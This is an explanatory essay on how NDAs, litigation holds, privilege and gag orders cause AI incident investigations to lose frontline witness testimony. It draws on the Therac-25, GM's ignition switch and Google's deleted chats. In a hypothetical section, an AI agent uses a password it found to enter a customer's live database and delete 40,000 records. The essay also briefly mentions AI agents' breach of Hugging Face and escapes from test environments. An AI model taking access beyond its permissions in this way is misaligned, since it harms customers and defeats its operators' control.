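# Confidentiality, gag orders and the loss of frontline knowledge in AI incident investigation

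## What the people present know, and how an investigation loses it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. After either one, the company that built or ran the system usually investigates, though sometimes a regulator, a safety board, a court or an outside research group does. Much of the evidence is in computer records. The rest is in the memory of frontline witnesses, meaning the employees, contractors and outside testers who were operating, testing, supervising or maintaining the system when it failed.

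Employers and their lawyers often restrict what people who were present at an incident may tell an investigator. Some restrictions are justified, such as those that keep the details of an unfixed security flaw secret. Others prevent the investigator from learning why the system failed and other users from learning that it failed.

Official definitions of an incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model that merely raises the risk of catastrophe. The paper also found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. A person who saw one may therefore know of a failure that no rule requires anyone to record.

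### Finding causes and assigning blame

A court deciding damages needs to know whether somebody breached a duty and how much harm the breach caused. It can stop once it has answered those questions or the parties have settled. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident also has to find out why the wrong action seemed natural to the operator, why the machine allowed it, and who had seen the same thing before.

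Aviation rules separate preventing accidents from assigning blame for them. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes prevention the "sole objective" of an accident investigation and excludes blame and liability, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follows a similar regulation, which defines its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", according to FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. The NTSB invites companies whose staff or products were involved to help establish the facts, but it bars people in legal positions, litigants, and representatives of claimants or insurers. In practice the separation is incomplete. Victims still sue and prosecutors still bring charges over the same crash, so a witness who talks freely to a safety board may be taking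 a legal risk.

There is also an engineering argument against stopping at blame. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, point out that almost any cause of an accident can count as human error, including a designer's failure to provide a backup, so the label explains very little. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that superficial inquiries usually blame the operators, and that they treat symptoms while leaving the deeper causes to produce more accidents.

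### What the witnesses know

The inventory of evidence in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranges from training data and model weights to logs, prompts, records of an agent's tool calls and the contents of a chip's memory, but it does not include interviews. A log can show that an operator dismissed an alert at 14:02, but the operator can explain what she thought the alert meant, what she expected to happen next, and whether everybody on the shift dismissed it too. She may also know that the official procedure was too slow to use and what people did instead, and she may remember complaining about the procedure to a particular manager in March.

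In AI, people in quite different jobs have this sort of knowledge. Safety drivers sit in automated cars to take over when the system errs, and one was in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Remote operators help vehicles from a distance. Both know how often the system needs a human to step in. Data labellers, who mark up examples or grade answers for training, know which instructions made no sense and how they guessed what was meant. Red-teamers, whom companies pay to provoke failures, know which attacks worked easily and which they had no time to finish. Engineers on call know which alarm everyone silences. Safety researchers know what they warned about before release and what reply they got.

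*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, rather than automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%, which gives staff more reason to doubt the next alarm. The detection figures show only who noticed a failure, and that person may not know its cause. Many of these incidents had to move between teams, so an investigator would probably need to interview several of them.

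Better record-keeping would capture part of this. Sidhu and colleagues want monitoring to preserve an incident's organisational background as well as its technical one: changes to safeguards after release, who approved them, and how staff are supposed to pass warnings upward. A company can document the official route for warnings, but an investigator has to ask the people present whether anyone used it.

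### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the accidents were never officially investigated; she and Turner pieced the story together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

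The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a beam with about a hundred times the current struck a target and passed through a filter that evened it out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the stronger beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would severely burn the patient. The previous model had independent hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

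On March 21, 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator entered a prescription and noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this as a "dose input 2" error, which did not help her. The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested, an apparent underdose, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when a second one hit him. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work. He died five months later. Simulations after the accident put his dose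 at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed.

Two AECL engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm looked for one and found nothing. The hospital resumed treatment on April 7.

Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. The patient died within three weeks. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked through the episode with the operator, who, as Leveson and Turner put it, "remembered exactly what she had done". After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54. The fault depended on how fast the data was entered, and Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. An AECL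 engineer called the next day to report that he could not reproduce the fault, and he succeeded after Hager told him to enter the data quickly.

The fault arose during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam kept its old settings. The operator triggered the fault because she was skilled and fast enough to finish a correction in that time.

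If the system had logged every keystroke with its time, as a modern one would, Hager might have found the sequence without her, but the log would not have explained why operators kept pressing "P". An operator from one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages because there were so many, and because her training had left her believing that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions. Leveson acknowledged in a 2017 article that such audit trails are now common, but wrote that investigators have so much data that the pattern is hard to see before a serious accident.

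Witnesses' memories also have limits. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received a fatal overdose. The operator was unsure what message he had seen, and it was unclear whether he had pressed a button or typed a command. The hospital physicist's tests with film and AECL's search of the code revealed more than the operator's recollection. In the code, AECL found a fault that no witness could have known about. A counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped a safety check.

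Some of the most useful knowledge was about events that hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that an older model, the Therac-20, blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and traced the blown fuses to the same bug, which the students triggered by editing in unusual ways. Separate hardware on the Therac-20 stopped the beam, so for years the fault had seemed like a nuisance.

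AECL told the other hospitals little about trouble with the machine. They learned of it only after further accidents, and mostly from one another. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, the physicist Tim Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, its engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL wrote to American users asking them to check the position of a component, but did not mention that a patient had been injured. When the Yakima hospital asked about an earlier patient's striped burn, AECL replied in February 1986 that no malfunction could have caused it and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital staff gave up and recorded "cause unknown". A month later, by Hager's account, AECL staff also told him they knew of no overexposures.

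AECL may not have meant to conceal anything. Leveson and Turner cite investigators from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, who found that the company had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. When users complained about incomplete information, AECL's representative answered that it did not wish to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Either way, the hospitals lacked the information. Sharing it might not have exposed the bug earlier, since the software errors behind the first three overdoses remain unknown. But Still's question came close to identifying the problem, and news of it would have given Hager a reason to keep his machine switched off in April. When users, regulators and the manufacturer reviewed all six accidents together in March 1987, they took one day to agree on what to do.

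### How testimony goes missing

An investigation can lose a witness's account in several ways, and they often combine.

- A contract may forbid it. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing information that it defines as confidential. A non-disparagement clause bars criticism of the company, even criticism that rests on public facts.
- Litigation changes who may talk to whom. A company that expects a lawsuit issues a litigation hold, an instruction to keep all records that may matter, and its lawyers may tell staff not to discuss the event. Legal privilege lets it withhold certain communications with lawyers and material prepared for the case, and a court or arbitrator can impose a gag order, forbidding a person to speak about the matter. Lawsuits also bring testimony out: much of what is known about the second Tyler accident comes from the operator's sworn deposition.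 But the programmer who wrote the Therac-25 software never gave one, because the parties settled first.
- The company controls the inquiry. It employs the witnesses and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, may hold information that nobody else has, such as a model's written reasoning. It can admit an outside evaluator, an independent organisation with access to test its models or examine an incident, and keep a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes recent inquiries as voluntary and too limited to answer important questions.
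- People fear blame. An operator who pressed "proceed" five times may mention it once if the interviewer seems to want a culprit.
- People fear dismissal, or another form of retaliation such as demotion or the loss of shares. The law forbids employers to punish certain reports, known as protected disclosures, but a witness may not know whether a conversation qualifies. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describe how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them a contact for outsiders examining its agents' July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, for mishandling sensitive information, which the three deny.

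Nobody can count the accounts that witnesses never gave, but a US government audit from the Therac years gives some idea of how much a regulator can miss. It found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At the time, the law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such events. Silenced witnesses may explain only a small part of what the FDA missed.

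### Reasons for keeping things confidential

Companies have trade secrets to protect. AECL refused to give users its source code, and an AI developer has at least as much reason to guard its model weights and training methods, which a competitor could copy. But protecting these secrets justifies few restrictions on testimony, because an investigator who wants to know why an engineer ignored an alarm will seldom need the weights.

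Security can justify silence for a time. A precise account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment also shows how to repeat the escape, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. That is a reason to delay publication or to tell investigators before the public, but not to withhold the account from investigators who can keep it secure.

It is harder to say when the need for privacy ends. An AI system's logs contain what users typed, sometimes about their health or families, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the obstacles to monitoring. Removing names gives some protection. Leveson and Turner describe the Therac patients' diagnoses, doses and injuries in detail without naming any of them, although anyone who knew a patient at one of those hospitals could probably have guessed who was being described.

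Fairness to the accused is a reason for caution early on, when the first explanation is often wrong. AECL first suspected a faulty switch at Hamilton and an electrical fault at Tyler. If it had suspected an employee instead, announcing that so early could have ended the person's career over a mistake that someone else, or no one, had made.

The last reason is candour. Secrecy can bring in testimony, because people say more when they trust the listener not to tell their employer, a prosecutor or the press. Annex 13 contains a paragraph on the non-disclosure of investigation records, and GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and frankly. The same idea supports confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows who the reporter is but keeps it secret. Anonymous reporting, in which nobody knows who the reporter is, protects the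 reporter better but makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. Hager needed many answers from the Tyler operator before the two of them could make the machine fail.

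## Preserving the evidence without silencing the witnesses

US law requires a company that expects a lawsuit to keep records that might matter in it. The law does not require the company to stop its staff from discussing what happened, or its engineers from writing down why. In practice, the same lawyers often tell staff to keep records and, in the same week, not to discuss or write about the incident. Staff may not realize that the law requires only the first.

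### When the duty begins

In the federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence starts when a party can reasonably foresee litigation, which may be months before anyone sues. A serious injury or a letter from a claimant's lawyer would usually be enough. A near miss may never trigger the duty, in which case a company can delete the logs on its usual schedule unless another rule applies. A company that wants to learn from near misses therefore needs its own rule for keeping those logs.

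Once the duty begins, lawyers send a litigation hold notice to everyone likely to have relevant records. In it, they describe the event, the period and the kinds of record they want, tell recipients not to delete anything, and usually ask for written confirmation. Technical staff must also switch off automatic deletion, because employees cannot save messages that a server erases overnight. With an AI system, the evidence most at risk may be the exact version of the model and its instructions, permissions and alarm settings, because engineers may overwrite all of these the same afternoon when they repair the system.

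Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge may do when a party loses electronic information. The judge considers whether the party should have kept the information, whether it took reasonable steps to do so, and whether the information can be restored or replaced. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The harshest penalties are telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, dismissing the case, and entering judgment by default. The judge may impose these only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard. The *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* points out that a court may infer that the loss was deliberate if the party had a separate legal duty to keep the record, knew of that duty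 and normally honoured it.

The rule applies only to information that once existed. A judge can penalise a company for deleting an engineer's message about a faulty alarm, but the rule provides no penalty if the engineer learned never to send such messages.

### Google's chats and its copied-in lawyers

Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on the history setting. When Epic Games and others sued over Google's app store, the company sent out hold notices but let employees decide which chats to keep. Its lawyers argued, in filings that Edelman collected in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule on preserving evidence "does not call for perfection". They also said the plaintiffs had not explained why the chats would contain anything not in the many emails, contracts and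 presentations Google had produced. After a hearing with witnesses, Judge James Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business communications, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recalled in *Epic v. Google* (2024). He told the jury that it could infer the lost chats would have hurt Google's case, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic.

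Google's argument that other documents would suffice in place of chat messages is even weaker after an accident. People say things in chat that they would leave out of a presentation, so an investigator who wants to know whether a whole shift ignored an alarm has good reason to start with the chat messages.

In his August 2024 decision in the US government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had also trained employees to copy its lawyers into emails about sensitive agreements, and that many did so without needing legal advice. Google at first withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged and had to release them after another review. Mehta did not impose sanctions, since he had already found against Google on the main question, but he warned that companies that leave preservation to individual employees do so at their own risk. Copying in a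 lawyer does not make an ordinary business email privileged, but it can keep the email from an investigator for months while lawyers argue about it.

### OpenAI's user logs

A court ordered OpenAI to preserve a very broad range of records without restricting what anybody could say. News organisations suing the company for copyright infringement complained in January 2025 that it was deleting logs of ChatGPT's output. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion, and OpenAI cited its users' choices and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order. Wang then directed it, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it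 would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it, and Wang refused to reconsider it three days later.

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified its breadth. Judge Sidney Stein, who was overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. He thought the court could infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Wang assured the company that the order was temporary and that nobody would publish the data, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

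*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that in October the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of September 26. OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continued to preserve data from certain listed accounts. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions in July 2026. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them for the plaintiffs' content.

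OpenAI's privacy objection was serious, since most of the people whose chats it kept had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Under the final terms, which would also suit an AI incident, the company moves the data to a separate store, limits who can read it and agrees when the duty to preserve it ends. Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Engineers would need to build these systems before an incident, because they are unlikely to manage it during one.

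### What privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers, or consultants helping them, prepare because they expect litigation. Opponents can sometimes obtain work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere, though courts protect a lawyer's own thoughts more strongly.

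The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and other staff. The tax authority demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had held that the privilege covered only senior staff who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected this limit because junior and middle-level employees often have the facts a company's lawyers need. It protected the answers and held that the government had not shown nearly enough need to see the notes.

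The Court also limited the privilege to communications, which matters a great deal to investigators because the facts themselves remain open to questioning. Suppose an operator tells the company's lawyer that she dismissed an alert. An opponent cannot make her repeat what she told the lawyer, but can ask her under oath whether she dismissed the alert. The limit does not give the opponent access to the lawyer's notes of the conversation, because those notes record communications. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which a former deputy sheriff mistakenly relied on the limit to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

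The Supreme Court thought its ruling left the government no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to the lawyers. Upjohn had supplied the names of those it interviewed, and tax officials had already questioned about 25 of them. But the government complained that the witnesses were scattered across the world and that Upjohn had forbidden them to answer questions it considered irrelevant. An outside researcher investigating an AI incident may have no list of names and no power to compel answers. Even a court may not hear from the operator until two years later, when the lawyer's notes from the first week would be a better record of what she remembered than her testimony.

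Lawyers also drew from the case a practice now known as the Upjohn warning. Before an interview, the company's lawyer tells the employee that the lawyer represents the company, not her. The conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up without her consent and pass what she said to a prosecutor or regulator. The lawyer also asks her to keep the conversation confidential. In 2009 an American Bar Association working group published a model warning under which the witness may discuss the facts of what happened but not the interview itself.

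That distinction is easy to miss in a tense meeting. If the lawyer says only "please keep this confidential", the operator may reasonably conclude that she cannot tell anyone about the accident. Some companies have gone further. In 2015 the US securities regulator penalised the contractor KBR for making witnesses get its lawyers' permission to discuss their interviews.

### The reports that nobody writes

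Cybersecurity provides the best evidence of what happens to an investigation when lawyers run it, because companies have had to deal with so many breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, treat the Capital One case as a turning point. In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million of the bank's customers. The day after discovering the breach, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a full report with a timeline, an account of which defences had failed, and recommended repairs. When customers sued, a federal court ordered the bank to give them the report because it had not shown that the report would have looked any different without a lawsuit. The bank had kept Mandiant on retainer since before the breach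 and had shared the findings with technical and management staff.

The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in January 2021. Hackers had published confidential information about one of its clients, a Chinese dissident. The firm said it had run two inquiries, one by its usual security supplier for business reasons and one by the consultants Duff & Phelps to help its outside lawyers. Judge James Boasberg found little in the record to support this claim. The supplier had produced no comparable findings, and Clark Hill had given the Duff & Phelps report to its own technical staff and the FBI. Boasberg ordered the firm to hand over the report.

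Judges had good reason to treat these as ordinary business reports. But their reasoning gave companies an incentive to share the reports with fewer of the people who could fix the system, because doing so made the reports easier to protect.

To find out how lawyers reacted, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Two researchers attended, using a common set of questions, and one took notes. They did not record the conversations because people had said recording would make them uncomfortable or lead them to withdraw. Afterwards they sent participants a summary and corrected minor points. They did not interview companies' general counsel, and they acknowledge that such interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it.

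None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told the security company not to write one. One said he had a written report in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs, and did not want nine written recommendations in case the client adopted only three and was attacked again.

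The restrictions affected the people who knew the systems best. One lawyer said employees with detailed technical knowledge left calls as soon as they had given investigators what they needed, so they missed the wider discussion, where they might have corrected a mistake. Investigators complained that questions had to go through lawyers and that short-lived evidence could disappear in the meantime. One regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because most of the time nobody wrote one.

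The lawyers had some reasonable concerns about written reports. In one breach, a chief executive blamed the IT director's infected computer, but timestamps then showed that the attack had started earlier. Some security firms also padded their recommendations to sell more work. But a company can label a guess as tentative and correct it later. Several investigators pointed out that a company that writes nothing cannot check a year later whether it made the repairs. The incidents with the worst findings were also the least likely to result in a report.

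### Does privilege make people candid?

The usual defence of privilege is that it encourages people to speak candidly with their lawyers. In *Upjohn* the Court added that without protection, companies would investigate themselves less thoroughly. It also repeated a warning from a 1947 case that if opponents could read lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

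The interviews on cybersecurity lend some support to this. When lawyers lost confidence that courts would protect reports, they commissioned fewer of them. But this is evidence about what companies will put in writing, and little evidence about what an operator will admit. The company controls the privilege, so an operator who fears dismissal has no particular reason to trust that it will protect her. She might speak more freely to an engineer who could promise that her account would not be used to discipline her.

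There is also evidence against the defence. Security assessments that companies commission before any breach get little legal protection, but most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought companies carried them out anyway because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. Still, the lack of protection led some lawyers to tone down the wording or keep the harshest assessments in draft.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for incident response that would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved. Companies would keep the privilege even if they shared findings with insurers or regulators. In return, they would have to disclose specified forensic evidence, possibly through automatic tools that copy server logs, disk images and files for use in later lawsuits. This exchange is sensible for a data breach, but it leaves a gap for an AI incident because no automatic tool would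 collect an operator's explanation of why she trusted the agent. A version for AI would also have to require companies to name their frontline witnesses and leave them free to answer questions.

### General Motors and its ignition switch

General Motors shows what can happen when a legal department learns about a danger one lawsuit at a time. Some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine while the car was moving, and then the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after its engineers first encountered the problem. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

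GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His 2014 *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* described years of meetings in which nobody took responsibility. Some employees told him they had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Staff had also received advice on wording, such as writing "issue" instead of "problem" and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", which would have made this defect hard for an engineer to find in the files.

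The lawyers were only one cause. Engineers had classed the stalling as a customer inconvenience, partly because they did not realise that the switch also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made that connection in a 2007 crash report. GM had a copy in its files, but the staff investigating the airbags did not use it for years. Meanwhile, GM's lawyers were settling claims over crashes in which the airbags had failed, and outside lawyers warned them that juries might award punitive damages. The lawyers handling those cases did not tell the company's chief lawyer about the pattern.

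After Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, her parents sued GM. An engineer working for them compared her switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number, which had misled GM's own investigators. The parents' lawyer put the evidence to the switch's designer under oath in April 2013. GM settled the case confidentially that September, and the first recall came five months later. GM already had the evidence, but the settlement made it harder for other owners to learn of a fault in cars they were still driving.

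In 2015 Judge Jesse Furman applied the distinction between communications and facts to Valukas's own inquiry. GM had published his report, but claimants also wanted the notes of his interviews with more than 200 people. Furman held that the notes were privileged. GM had produced millions of pages of documents, and the claimants could question the witnesses themselves. The outcome was fair to litigants who could compel testimony, but it did not help safety researchers, who had no such power.

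### Protective orders and sealing

Confidentiality can arise in a lawsuit in several ways, each of which restricts different people. A judge who finds good cause, such as the need to protect a trade secret, can issue a protective order limiting what the parties do with material they receive from each other. The order normally covers only information obtained through the lawsuit. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld such an order partly because the newspaper could still publish the same information if it came from another source. An engineer who saw an AI system fail therefore does not lose the right to describe the failure merely because her employer later gives the logs to a claimant under a protective order.

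Sealing hides documents or testimony in the court's files, and it generally requires a stronger reason because the public has a presumptive right to see them. A confidential settlement is a private contract that the parties can usually sign without a judge's approval. It may bind the injured person, whose account might be the only one from outside the company.

Legislators and regulators have tried to stop court orders and private agreements from concealing safety information. A 1990 Florida law bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes contracts meant to conceal one unenforceable. In 2016 the US road safety regulator recommended that protective orders and settlements in vehicle cases include a clause allowing the parties to give it safety information. Litigants in AI cases could copy that clause with little loss of confidentiality, since it would allow them to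 disclose trade secrets only to the regulator.

### Who should lead the inquiry

A company can put its lawyers in charge of the inquiry, put its engineers in charge, or run two inquiries in parallel.

| Who leads | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | The company can get frank legal advice and has the best chance of keeping the findings from opponents | Engineers may get the findings late, second-hand or not at all |
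| Engineers | People who understand the system write down what failed and can repair it | Opponents can probably obtain the report, and engineers may overlook faults in their own design |
| Both, separately | Staff get a usable technical account while lawyers prepare for litigation | It costs more, witnesses must answer twice, and a court may not believe the separation |

Parallel inquiries have kept an investigation confidential at least once. After hackers stole payment-card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the card companies' rules required Target to have the breach investigated and share the results. Target's lawyers directed a second investigation, and in 2015 a court protected that work from disclosure. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that others had misread the case as a strategy for any breach. None of the lawyers in the study ran two inquiries primarily to protect privilege,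 and they generally thought doing so was too expensive.

For a serious AI incident, the expense of two inquiries is easier to justify if the aim is to keep the technical account open. Engineers should lead the main inquiry, include someone who did not build the system, and assume that opponents will read the report. Lawyers can run a smaller inquiry, limited to legal advice, with its own people and files, but they should not control who hears the engineers' findings. Under US evidence rules, a claimant generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the company was at fault. That protection may not extend to a written recommendation the company ignored, and no arrangement of inquiries will remove that risk.

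### The first 72 hours

In a hypothetical case, a software company's AI agent maintains customers' databases. At 14:10 on a Tuesday, the agent is clearing out old test accounts when it finds a password in a shared file, uses it to enter a customer's live system and deletes 40,000 records. A support contractor notices a strange message. The engineer on call stops the agent at 14:32.

| Time since the incident | What people do |
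|---|---|
| 0 to 2 hours | The engineer cuts off the agent's access and copies its working state before anyone restarts it. She writes down the time of each step. |
| 2 to 8 hours | Technical staff pause automatic deletion of logs, chats and call recordings, and ask outside suppliers to do the same. They save the model version, instructions, permissions and alarm settings. A lawyer sends the hold notice, including to contractors. |
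| 8 to 24 hours | An engineering lead lists everyone who operated, tested or supervised the agent that week. She invites each of them to write down what they saw and expected, and explains that a court may later obtain the account. |
| 24 to 48 hours | Engineers draft a timeline that separates facts from guesses. Privacy staff move customers' data to a restricted store and set a date to review it. Lawyers open a separate file and check the deadlines for reporting to government. |
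| 48 to 72 hours | The witnesses correct the timeline. The company warns other customers who use the agent, withholds details of the password flaw until engineers fix it, and sets a date to lift that restriction. |

The order of some steps matters. Engineers will want to restart the agent quickly to restore the customer's data, but a restart could erase its working state. The contractor's job might end on Friday, after which the IT department would normally wipe his laptop. People should write their own accounts before they see the timeline, because seeing it could change what they think they remember.

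### A hold notice that leaves people free to speak

The company could send the following notice on Tuesday evening, after a lawyer has adapted it to local law.

> **Please keep all records about Tuesday's database incident**
>
> On Tuesday afternoon one of our AI agents deleted records from a customer's live database. Someone may sue us, so we must keep anything that could help to explain what happened.
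>
> Please do not delete, edit or tidy up any record about this agent, its permissions or its alarms, from January 1 onward. This includes email, chats, tickets, notebooks, photographs and messages on your own phone. Turn off disappearing messages. If you are about to leave the company or return a laptop, call us first.
>
> Please keep writing things down. You may record what you saw, analyse the failure, disagree with a colleague's explanation and recommend repairs. Make clear what you know and what you are guessing. A court may read what you write, but never leave out a safety problem for that reason. Copy in a lawyer only if you want legal advice.
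>
> You may discuss what happened with your colleagues, your union and your own lawyer. You may also report it to any government agency and answer its questions. You do not need our permission, and you do not have to tell us. No confidentiality agreement you have signed with us changes this.
>
> If one of our lawyers interviews you, that lawyer works for the company, not for you. Please keep the interview itself private. You may still share the facts. For example, if you saw an alarm at 14:12, you may tell an investigator about it even if you have already told our lawyer.
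>
> Please do not publish customers' data, or details of the password flaw before we fix it. Your usual duties of confidentiality apply to the press and social media, except where the law protects you, for example when you talk about your working conditions.
>
> No manager may punish you for using these freedoms. If one tries, contact the board member named below.
>
> This notice applies until we cancel it in writing. We will review it on June 1.

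## Finding out what witnesses' contracts forbid

Such a notice frees a company's staff to talk to government agencies, but not to an outside researcher investigating the same incident. Most witnesses will have signed something that appears to forbid talking to the researcher. The researcher should ask what a witness has signed before asking what happened, because a witness who starts talking first may breach a contract. The company could then sue the witness, or the researcher for encouraging the breach.

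A witness may have signed one agreement on joining, another to receive shares, a third on leaving, and perhaps a confidentiality statement at an internal interview. A contractor may have one agreement with a staffing agency and another with the AI company. An outside tester may have accepted the terms by ticking a box. Fortune (2019) reported that Google, Apple and Amazon expected every low-level employee and contractor to sign an NDA, along with vendors and visitors. In a survey covered by HR Dive, about 45% of US workers reported having an NDA, while a larger dataset from a pay-comparison website put the figure at 57%.

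Witnesses often have no copy of what they signed, or believe they are not allowed to show it to anyone. They can normally show it to their own lawyer. The investigator can also ask the company for its blank standard forms, which contain no information about any individual.

### Reading the agreements

How much a witness can say usually depends on how the contract defines confidential information. A narrow definition lists things like source code, customer data and unreleased products. A broad one covers nearly everything the witness learned at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, quote a contract from the Weinstein Company, a film producer, that covered any "non-public information" about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. A definition that broad would prevent a witness from disclosing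 that a whole shift had ignored an alarm.

The investigator should check whether a non-disparagement clause exempts truthful statements and whether it is mutual, meaning that the company has also promised not to criticise the witness. If it is mutual, each side may have to release the other.

A contract that requires witnesses to tell the company about contact with investigators can do as much damage as one that forbids the contact. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, said in interviews with the US Congress's auditors that some NDAs require people to tell the company under investigation about any contact with law enforcement (GAO, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). Some witnesses agreed to help the FTC only after telling the company, which gave it time to prepare its answers and shape testimony. If a contract requires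 the company's consent, the company can also refuse.

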